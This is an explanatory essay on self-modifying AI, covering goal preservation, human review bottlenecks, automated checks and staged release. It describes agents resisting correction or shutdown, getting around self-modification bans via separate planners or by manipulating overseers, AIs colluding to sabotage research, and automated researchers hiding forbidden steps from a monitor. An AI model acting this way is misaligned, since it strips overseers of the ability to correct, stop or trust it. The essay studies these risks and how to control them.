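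Research on tiling agents looks for better conditions. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes one such project, calls a set of properties tiling if no self-modification will change them once an agent and its successor both have them. Honesty, for instance, would tile if, once an honest agent had built an honest successor, every later successor would be honest too. The project treats self-trust as the bottleneck, because an agent that can't justifiably trust its own later reasoning may have a reason to modify it.

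One way forward is to replace proof with probability. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research programme MATS, describes work based on logical induction, a model of a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. One reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the question is when the first should trust the second. The mathematics of an agent trusting its successor could therefore also apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI.

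Such results still depend on strong assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of online research notes, examines a theorem that assumes an agent makes no error about what its future self will find best. If the agent can be wrong by up to ε, a self-modification might look up to ε better than making no change. For the problem to disappear, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, for every self-modification it might consider. The notes don't show that any agent would achieve this.

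The Löbian obstacle applies most directly to agents that require proof before modifying themselves, such as the Gödel machine. A system that relies on tests doesn't face it in this form, although the small risk of error in each change can add up over many changes.

### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how four small flaws would affect the realistic agent: choosing slightly worse actions than the best available, having a slightly wrong utility function, holding slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and discounting the future too heavily. Only the first can produce a loss that grows over time.

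Let ε be the most total value that the agent's imperfect choices can cost, judged from the start. By step t, self-modification can have reduced the value it will go on to obtain by as much as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)),

where the second term is the most that any agent could obtain.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss at step t looks smaller from the start by a factor of γ^(t−1), so an agent that tolerates a tiny loss today may accept a change that will be ruinous much later. Suppose that γ is 0.99, which makes the greatest possible total 100, and that ε is 0.1:

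| Steps of possible self-modification | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 15 |
| 688 | 100 |

More short-sighted agents can deteriorate sooner. If γ is 0.9 and the initial error is the same 0.1% of the maximum, the agent can lose everything within 66 steps. An agent with the same initial error that couldn't modify itself would never exceed that error.

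Flawed knowledge doesn't have this effect, because an agent that chooses perfectly won't make a change that looks bad according to its own nearly correct beliefs. But the loss can still be large even if it doesn't grow. With γ at 0.99 and beliefs that misjudge probabilities by up to one percentage point at each step, the upper bound on the loss is 99.5 out of 100, and the worst-case loss is at least half of that.

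Tětek and colleagues calculated the worst case, and don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their agent can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody can correct it. They present the result as a reason to study ways for people to correct such systems.

### Why a system that keeps its goals may refuse correction

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change its goals and shut it down. The realistic agent isn't corrigible because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it will resist if its designers try to fix a mistake in its utility function.

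Suppose the designers of the chess agent rewarded it for winning but now want it to help beginners learn, which sometimes means passing up a win. The corrected agent would average 0.4 per move on the current utility function, which is worth 4, while the uncorrected agent's play is worth 6. The agent refuses the correction for the same reason it refused to make every outcome score 1. Both changes lower its expected score on its current function, and the calculation doesn't account for whether a change repairs the agent's goal or corrupts it.

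Goal preservation therefore protects whatever goals a system has when it becomes able to protect them. This prevents drift if the goals are right, but makes the error very hard to remove if they are wrong. It can also defeat designers' precautions. Designers might build an agent that revises its goals as it learns more about what people want, or one that occasionally tries an action that looks inferior, in case its beliefs are mistaken. A realistic agent may remove both features, because each lowers the score it expects.

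Shutdown raises the same difficulty. Omohundro expected his chess robot to resist being turned off, since it could then play no more chess. One proposed remedy is to make the system uncertain about its goal. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) cites a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep the off switch because the person may know something about the goal that the AI doesn't. Gans objects that this works only if the AI already shares the person's interests. His objection is strong for an AI with a badly specified goal, which is when people would most need the switch.

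If an agent can modify itself, its corrigibility also has to survive each change. The agent might allow people to switch it off and yet have no reason to give its successor an off switch.

### Getting round a ban

Developers could avoid some of these problems by forbidding self-modification altogether. Omohundro doubted that this would work on a powerful system, because the system would look for ways around any barrier, including blocked access to its code. If developers gave it an aversion to changing itself, it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and change only that layer.

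For example, a coding agent that may not edit the planning part of its scaffold could write a separate planning program and send every question to it. Its own code would stay the same, but its behaviour would change as much as if it had edited itself. A rule against writing planning software would prevent this, but it would also block a good deal of legitimate work. Tětek and colleagues also mention less direct ways around a restriction, such as manipulating the person in charge or influencing how people develop a future AI.

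Omohundro called trying to keep such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task". That may be true of a system much more capable than the people trying to restrict it. The claim is less convincing for a weaker system whose developers control which programs it can run and how much computing power it has.

Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* recommends removing an AI's incentive to improve itself instead of relying on a block. It argues that the first artificial general intelligences should probably not improve themselves as quickly as possible, because large gains in capability between training and use are a main reason to expect alignment to be hard. But if a system is blocked from improving itself and still has a strong incentive to do so, it will look for ways to defeat its own safety measures. The article treats this as a corrigibility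 problem and describes what a solution should achieve, but doesn't give a method.

The obvious methods have flaws. A penalty for self-modification leaves the system free to build a separate planner. A very modest goal can limit growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible. But few people would have a use for a system with such a goal.

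Even a goal with a clear end point can give a machine an incentive to keep acquiring resources. Gans repeats an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine told to make a million paperclips and stop. Since the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, it may go on acquiring resources to check. Designers could let it stop once it was 99% sure, but they would need a suitable stopping rule for every goal they gave it.

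### Why an AI might not want a successor

The incentive to self-improve may be weaker than Omohundro thought. If people can't be sure of controlling an AI more capable than themselves, an AI may have the same problem with a more capable successor, and so may prefer not to create one.

Gans builds an economic model of this idea. In his model, agents differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. He makes two assumptions:

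- An AI can improve itself only by switching on separate AIs that specialise in particular tasks.
- Gaining power over others requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which has no power of its own, would defeat that goal by switching on a specialist AI for gaining power. The specialist would soon be the stronger of the two and would use all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. If the paperclip AI leaves it off, it can make at least some. It would still switch on research specialists, because it can withhold resources from them and they have the same reason not to create a power specialist. Gans concludes that such an AI would have to obtain its resources through voluntary trade, and that its existence would not make people worse off.

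He also considers whether the paperclip AI could give the power specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. The specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it might keep accumulating power and resist being switched off.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can improve itself while committing its later versions to its original goal. His separation of research from power is also doubtful for general-purpose systems, because a model that can design a better factory may also be able to plan how to take control of one.

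Salib drops the assumption about specialists and argues that even an AI that retrains itself can't be sure of keeping its goals. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal, which is how it earns the reward. It trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting metal is faster, so it makes more paperclips and comes to value casting. The successor does better by the developers' measure, but the original AI has created a rival that wants the same metal for a different purpose.

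Copying itself exactly doesn't necessarily help an AI achieve its goal. If the goal is to maximise the metal that it bends personally, each copy will want to bend the metal itself, so their goals compete. Salib considers faster hardware a safer improvement, but a large increase in speed could still change the system's priorities, and people would be more likely to notice the hardware being built.

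Whether an AI would act on this worry depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib expects recognition to come first, because most people can follow the argument, and the ability to set a successor's goals to come last, because nobody has worked out how to do it. An AI that developed in this order would put off improving itself until it could do so safely. If aligning a successor were easier than improving one, an AI might never pause. But people, who can already improve AI, would then probably solve alignment soon too.

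Salib suggests that such AIs might also cooperate to stop people from building more capable systems, by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code. He says this might save humanity from superintelligence, but for a developer it would be a serious loss of control. The AIs in his account hold back from improving themselves because they want to preserve their goals, and the same motive would lead them to sabotage a safer replacement with different goals, or a repair to themselves.

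Omohundro and Salib agree that a capable system would try to keep its goals, but disagree about whether it could improve itself without risking them. If both are partly right, a system would readily make changes whose effects it could check, such as adding a faster search tool, and would avoid changes whose effects it couldn't check, such as retraining its own weights.

### Models without a written goal

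Every agent in these arguments has a definite goal that it can use to compare possible futures. A language model has no such goal written down. Developers train it with a reward, but the finished model is a collection of weights, with no line of code that it could change to "return 1".

You can describe any model as if it had a utility function because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, any behaviour is optimal under a function that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. But we can't use such a description to predict whether the model would resist a change. Omohundro's drives apply only to a system that has preferences about what happens after its present task, some ability to foresee how a change would affect those outcomes, and an opportunity to act. A chatbot that answers a question and stops may have none of these, while an agent that manages a project for months could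 have all of them.

Omohundro expected systems to become more like ideal agents over time, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and end up no better off. Competitors have an incentive to exploit such preferences, which gives a system that examines itself another reason to remove them. Training may also remove inconsistencies that lower the reward, but it does not select against the others.

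Of the three agents, the ignorant one most resembles the systems researchers have built. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, often produced versions that could no longer edit code. An agent that foresaw this result would avoid it. A loop that could edit its own test might behave like the hedonistic agent, even if no model in it had a higher score as its goal, because it would favour any version that changed the test to give itself full marks.

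Trained models can still acquire goals in a looser sense, and these may differ from what their developers rewarded. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests with keys in a virtual environment. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. If a system like this protected its goals, it would preserve one that its developers never intended.

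A model that rewrites itself would also have trouble finding the goal it was trying to protect. A realistic agent can consult its utility function, but whatever goals a trained model has are spread across billions of weights that neither the model nor its developers can read. This makes it harder for the model to preserve its goals deliberately, which strengthens Salib's case against retraining. It gives the model much less reason to avoid editing its scaffold, because those edits don't change the weights. Most of the gains from self-modification so far have come from scaffold edits.

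In May 2024, Salib also predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AIs. GPT-4 could already explain the danger that a more capable AI might pose to a less capable one. Yet later models have helped to build their successors, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This suggests that a model can describe a risk to itself without acting to avoid it. It doesn't refute Salib, because people chose to build those successors and his argument excludes systems that merely serve as tools.

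The result on imperfect agents seems closer to real systems, since no trained model always makes the best choice. But Tětek and colleagues assume the agent's error never exceeds a fixed size, while a trained model may do well thousands of times and then make one very large mistake. They suggest studying random errors of that kind, which could considerably change the rate of deterioration.

No theorem here implies that a trained model must resist correction. Developers can reward a model for stopping when told to and for accepting changes to its instructions, and it may learn to do both. But it may instead learn something narrower, as the chest-opening system did. A model that accepted every correction in short training exercises might not accept one that cancelled weeks of its work. Later training could also weaken the habit, since even harmless fine-tuning has made some models less safe.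 Developers would therefore have to test for corrigibility again after each significant modification, for instance by ordering the system to stop halfway through a long task and restoring an earlier version.

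## How much does human verification slow improvement?

Suppose an AI developer improves its system in ten-day cycles, spending eight days writing changes, running experiments and testing, and two days on human review. If AI makes the first eight days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days, but the review still takes two. Each cycle then takes 2.8 days, so the developer completes cycles about 3.6 times as fast as before.

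Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise that figure above five, because the two days of review would remain. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why extra processors speed up a program only so far. If p is the share of the original time that a new tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that share, then

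speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Here p is 0.8, which gives these results:

| AI speeds up its part by | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up | Share of cycle spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 days | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 times | 2.8 days | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times | 2.08 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| No limit | 2 days | 5 | 100% |

In this model, human verification slows improvement without stopping it. With AI that is ten times as fast, a developer that reviewed nothing would finish a cycle in 0.8 days, 3.5 times as fast as one that reviewed everything. But the one that reviewed everything would still improve 3.6 times as fast as it did before it had the AI. As AI gets faster, the gap widens and skipping the review becomes more tempting.

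Review matters less if other steps are slow too. If three of the eight days are training runs that AI can't shorten, the cycle takes 5.5 days with review and 3.5 without, so skipping review makes the developer only about 1.6 times as fast.

The model also assumes that the AI sits idle while people review its work. If the AI started on the next batch instead, the developer would finish a cycle every two days. But the AI would be building on unapproved changes, and if reviewers rejected one, the developer would have to redo whatever depended on it.

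A two-day review also means that each round of self-improvement takes at least two days, whatever the value of the feedback parameter r. Each round could still bring a larger change, but people would probably need longer to review it.

### Reviewing a sample

Suppose that each cycle produces 1,000 changes. If people review a random tenth of them, the review takes 0.2 days and the cycle takes one day, which is ten times as fast as the original. But suppose that five of the 1,000 changes are harmful. The chance that the sample misses all five is

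900/1000 × 899/999 × 898/998 × 897/997 × 896/996 ≈ 0.59.

So in about 59% of such cycles, the reviewers would find nothing wrong. When they did find a harmful change, they would usually find only one, and the others would take effect unless the discovery prompted a wider search. The reviewers would have to check about 37% of the changes to have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the five.

Sampling is much better at detecting common problems than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using it to check whether researchers still understand the work that AI does for them. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it, without letting an AI answer for them. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on that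 work.

If a quarter of a company's work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 90 audits if 5% of the work would fail, and more than 900 if 0.5% would, which is the rate of harmful changes in the example above. The proposal is therefore well suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, but it still needs a trial at a leading AI company.

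To catch rare harmful changes, reviewers have to look where harm is most likely. Changes to training, evaluation or permissions are good candidates for full review, because they can affect every later change. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 changes are of this sensitive kind, and that they include four of the five harmful ones. If reviewers recognise every harmful change they read, the options compare as follows:

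| What people review | Review time | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Harmful changes missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 days | 2.8 days | 3.6 | 0 |
| A random tenth | 0.2 days | 1 day | 10 | 4.5 |
| All sensitive changes | 0.2 days | 1 day | 10 | 1 |
| All sensitive changes, taking three times as long over each | 0.6 days | 1.4 days | 7.1 | 1 |
| All sensitive changes and a random tenth of the rest | 0.38 days | 1.18 days | 8.5 | 0.9 |

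For the same 0.2 days of work, reviewing the sensitive changes misses one harmful change, while random sampling misses 4.5. But this advantage depends on harmful changes being concentrated in the sensitive categories. The hyperagents' instruction to skip certificate checks was an ordinary line of guidance about writing code, so a review of sensitive changes might well have missed it. Also sampling the other changes barely improves the result in any one cycle, but over many cycles it can show whether harmful changes are occurring outside the sensitive categories.

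The changes also have to be sorted into routine and sensitive ones. A program can do this quickly by checking which files each change edits, but a change to a shared library can alter a test without touching the test's file. The system that proposes the changes should not sort them, since it could label a sensitive change as routine.

### What happens when reviewers have too much to read

Real reviewers miss things, and they probably miss more when they are overloaded. The best evidence comes from software development. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before merging them into the shared code.

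Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. By then Claude was writing most of the company's code. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in how much code each engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if every change is to have human review, somebody still has to read all of that code, including the lines that add little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review had already become the bottleneck.

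The most detailed figures come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
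| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for detailed review, much like the two days in the model.

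Much of the work at this company didn't wait for reviewers, although Amdahl's law assumes that work does. The slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the rise in volume. The company kept up by letting more code bypass human reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

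The worry is that people will approve changes they haven't understood. *On Autopilot?* (2026) supports this worry. It found that most open-source pull requests produced by a person working with an AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. However, a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to understand the change, because a reviewer may read it carefully and find nothing to say.

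Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source repositories, most of them from AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on pull requests that showed signs of AI use and by 54% on the rest. Part of that drop may be due to longer code, since extra lines don't always need extra comments.

Reviewers still pay attention to AI's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents with human programmers. Pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments than people's did, although all five agents' work merged faster. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So people may examine AI's code closely when they review it, but review a smaller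 share of the total.

### What merge and revert rates show

The same company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the shared code, fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, programmers opened pull requests for bug fixes somewhat more often, but they also opened more for new features, so they were busier in general.

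These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If overloaded reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code, engineers would have undone it within days.

The figures are a much weaker measure of how well people review, since a reviewer who approves everything produces a merge rate of 100%. The rate also depends on who submits the pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most in predicting whether one would merge.

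*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot with a baseline of unreviewed ones. Reviewed pull requests from people had a slightly higher merge rate than the baseline, while those from bots had a merge rate 21.5% lower. The paper uses merging as a rough measure of quality, but project maintainers who distrusted bots would produce the same result even if the bots' code were just as good.

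A revert rate counts only the faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and decided to undo. A change that gives an agent access to a folder it doesn't need may break nothing, so nobody reverts it. When the number of changes grows quickly, the revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI adoption was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, but 1.8 times as many pull requests.

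A more direct test is to plant harmful changes and count how many the reviewers catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company checks whether its oversight would catch an AI trying to sabotage research. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted changes, even full review might miss about two of the five harmful changes in the earlier example.

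### Four controls

A developer can also reduce how much people need to read. In their September 2026 survey of self-improving AI, Gong and colleagues set out four controls that save different amounts of human time.

Limiting what an agent may change can save the most review time. A coding agent might be free to propose new skills but unable to edit its security tests or expand its own permissions, so nobody has to review such edits. The developer can also limit what the agent learns from, for example by preventing it from storing text from untrusted websites in permanent memory. The drawback is that people have to make any improvements to the parts the agent can't change.

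Automatic checks on proposed changes save time by removing bad candidates before anyone reads them. The developer can test a candidate in an isolated copy of the system, or run it alongside the live version on the same tasks without using its answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded its broken agents in this way. No automatic check can judge every possible change correctly, so Gong and colleagues treat a passed check as evidence for approving a change, and somebody still has to decide. The checks also have to cover combinations of changes, because two changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

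Having a system's changes approved separately from the system that proposes them usually takes human time, but it makes the time people spend on review more worthwhile because the system can't certify its own work. The separation has to be strictest for changes to the evaluator or the update procedure. For instance, if an update rewrites the script that approves updates, neither the new script nor the system that wrote it should be able to approve that update.

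Keeping the records needed to reverse a change takes little human time, because software can log where each change came from, which tests it passed, who approved it, what permissions it added and what the system later built from it. If the developer can reliably undo a low-risk change, people can review it after it takes effect. The review takes just as many hours, but the next cycle doesn't have to wait for it.

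The log should also include rejected proposals. Gong and colleagues give an example with two candidates, one that acts harmfully 10% of the time and another 30%. The average is 20%, so a gate that always selects the worse one raises the risk by ten percentage points. Someone who saw only the accepted changes could not tell whether the gate had rejected safer candidates or there were none.

Undoing a change can be hard. Suppose an agent saved a harmful skill in version 40 and has reached version 60. Going back to version 39 removes the skill but also discards about 20 versions of useful work. With a complete record, the developer could instead disable the skill and retest only what came from it. Deleting the skill alone may not be enough, because the agent may have copied part of it into other skills, or another model may have been trained on its output. And if the agent controls a power grid,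 restoring its old software won't end a blackout that has already begun.

The record also has to be accurate. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) recommends reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always produce the same output, so that an outsider can rebuild a version and check that it matches. It cites researchers who managed this for seven deep-learning models, but random numbers, differences in hardware and the cost of retraining make it difficult for large language models. Reproducibility matters when somebody needs to prove how a model was made, but a developer can restore an old model without it, from a saved copy of the weights.

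### Using AI to check AI

If AI could do three-quarters of the review in the ten-day example almost instantly, people would need only half a day for the rest. The cycle would then take 1.3 days, making the developer about 7.7 times as fast as it was originally.

AI review already catches some mistakes that people miss. Anthropic uses Claude to check every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws. When the company applied this review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would also have missed the other two-thirds.

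In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a more ambitious arrangement in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built "automated alignment researchers", agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of another model. They tested these agents on ten kinds of failure, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The models being repaired were small, with roughly two to seven billion weights.

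Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours, and repeated the same steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, chooses a training method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
2. An AI monitor reads the code to check that the method uses no test data and no output from a stronger model. Another checks that the code matches the paper.
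3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the result and posts it for the other agents to see.

For each safety benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

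The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for excessive agreement to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also did better than people. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But the comparison favoured the agents, because they made well over a hundred attempts at most of the failures, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned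 $150 an hour.

The saving in review time may matter more than the comparison with human researchers. The agents tried about 1,660 methods, and one person checking them all at an hour each would have needed more than 40 working weeks. A search like this discards nearly everything it tries, so people could concentrate on designing the benchmarks and examining the ten winners. The short papers help because a person can read what a method does without rerunning it.

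The agents were changing other, much smaller models, so this was not self-modification. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten failures. This test is nearer to an AI preparing its own successor, but the results cover only those ten failures.

The researchers chose problems with clear public tests, and they acknowledge that automated research is more dangerous where people have to judge the results themselves. Tests can also miss problems nobody thought to look for. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour.

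### When a checker shares the system's errors

The researchers examined 1,601 records of the agents' work and found cheating in about 38 of them (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve their code. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the researchers' monitoring detected. The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it would likely miss any mistake caused by a blind spot in the model.

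A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the second checker misses 80% of what the first one missed, 8% get past both.

Gong and colleagues point out that using a different prompt or even a different model doesn't guarantee that checkers are independent, because models trained on the same data can share biases. A system may behave better when it can predict a test, so unpredictable tests help. Developers can also use different kinds of evidence, for example by having one checker read the code and another observe it running. They can then plant known faults to see whether both checkers miss the same ones.

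Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until developers have strong evidence that it is adequate. This rule is sensible for changes to training, evaluation and permissions, but a human reviewer isn't necessarily independent of the AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of a change will probably miss whatever the AI missed. To check the change independently, she has to read the code or run it herself, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

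## What is the case for releasing capability in stages?

A developer that relies on busy reviewers and imperfect automatic checks will sooner or later approve a harmful change. Staged release is meant to make this happen while the system can still do little damage. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can test their control over a system only once it exists.
2. Their first attempts at control will contain mistakes.
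3. Mistakes with a less capable system usually do less harm and are easier to reverse.
4. Developers should therefore increase capability in small steps, and each step should wait for evidence from the last.

Suppose a coding agent tends to delete folders it wrongly classifies as unused. If it does this in an isolated copy of a project, an engineer can restore the folder in minutes and fix the fault. If it first does this while managing a company's live systems and their backups, the company may have no copy from which to recover the data.

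Theory can give some warning about systems nobody has built, but the work on idealised agents shows that these warnings depend heavily on assumptions that trained models may not meet. Step 3 also has exceptions. Even a fairly weak model can do permanent harm if its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that control at one level of capability is evidence about control at the next. If that is false, a developer that waits for evidence gains little more than time.

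### From Omohundro to GPT-2

Omohundro, who thought it hopeless to stop powerful systems from improving themselves, proposed in 2014 to control the order in which people build them. He called this "safe-AI scaffolding", after the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. Developers would start with tightly constrained systems that they could prove safe, then use those systems to help design and check less constrained ones. The plan depends on proofs about realistic systems, which are as hard to find as they were for the Gödel machine. Developers could follow the same order with tests instead of proofs, but they would lose the guarantee of safety.

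In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One of them calls for strict safety and control measures on any system designed to improve or copy itself recursively in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or numbers. The principle permits recursive self-improvement under these controls, but it doesn't specify the measures or how to tell whether they work.

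The best-known early example of staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers used the intervals to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output. But two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August, so by November OpenAI was holding back very little. The stages also limited only public access, and OpenAI's own staff could use the full model as they liked throughout.

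### Access, autonomy and permission to modify

Limiting public access to GPT-2 made sense because the danger came from the public's use of the model. A model that helps build its successor is dangerous in other ways, so a developer has to stage things other than public access to control it.

| What the developer stages | An early step | A late step | What this limit alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
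| Public access | A few trusted testers use the model | Anyone can use it | Everything the model does inside the laboratory |
| Autonomy inside the laboratory | The model suggests experiments and a person starts each one | The model runs experiments for weeks without supervision | What people build with its results |
| Permission to modify itself or its successors | The model edits its own notes | The model designs and runs its successor's training | What the model does in its other work |

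Limits on public access don't stop a developer from using its models internally to build better ones. Suppose a company finishes model A in January and withholds it until July to test it. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of A write code and prepare data for model B. The company finishes B in April, and B helps to build model C by June. When the public first sees A, the company is two generations ahead. The delay hasn't slowed this loop, and it may have sped it up, because processors that would have served customers were free to run more research agents. It has also kept outside researchers from finding faults in A before the company used it to build B.

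Company policies are only partly designed for this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, applies to models released externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before more of the company's staff could use it.

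In November 2026, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures cover the first two rows of the table better than the third, because a model that never reaches the internet can still prepare flawed training data for its successor.

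### What a stage must show

A stage should test whether people can predict, correct, stop and reverse what the system does. For an agent that edits its own scaffold, the developer could write down in advance which kinds of edit they expect and compare them with the edits the agent makes. The developer could also change the agent's instructions halfway through a task and order it to stop during an update. They could then restore an earlier version and check that nothing from the later version remains. A stopping time such as 35 seconds is useful only if the system can't do serious damage in less time than that.

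The developer then has to explain why these results justify the next step. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about development as well as deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. A developer could therefore need a safety case before training a model further, even with no plan to release it.

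A safety case for letting an agent edit its own scaffold might claim that no edit can give the agent new permissions. It could support this by claiming that permissions are stored outside the scaffold, that the agent can't write to that storage, and that an alarm sounds if anything else writes to it. Each claim would need its own evidence, such as a code review or an attempted attack. This structure makes the case easier to challenge, because a critic can ask which claim a failed test undermines.

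Early safety cases can be simple. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects a safety case about AI sabotage to rely at first on what the models cannot do. Once models can carry out sabotage, the developer needs evidence that its restrictions would stop them or that they have no tendency to try.

### How much 3,000 clean runs can prove

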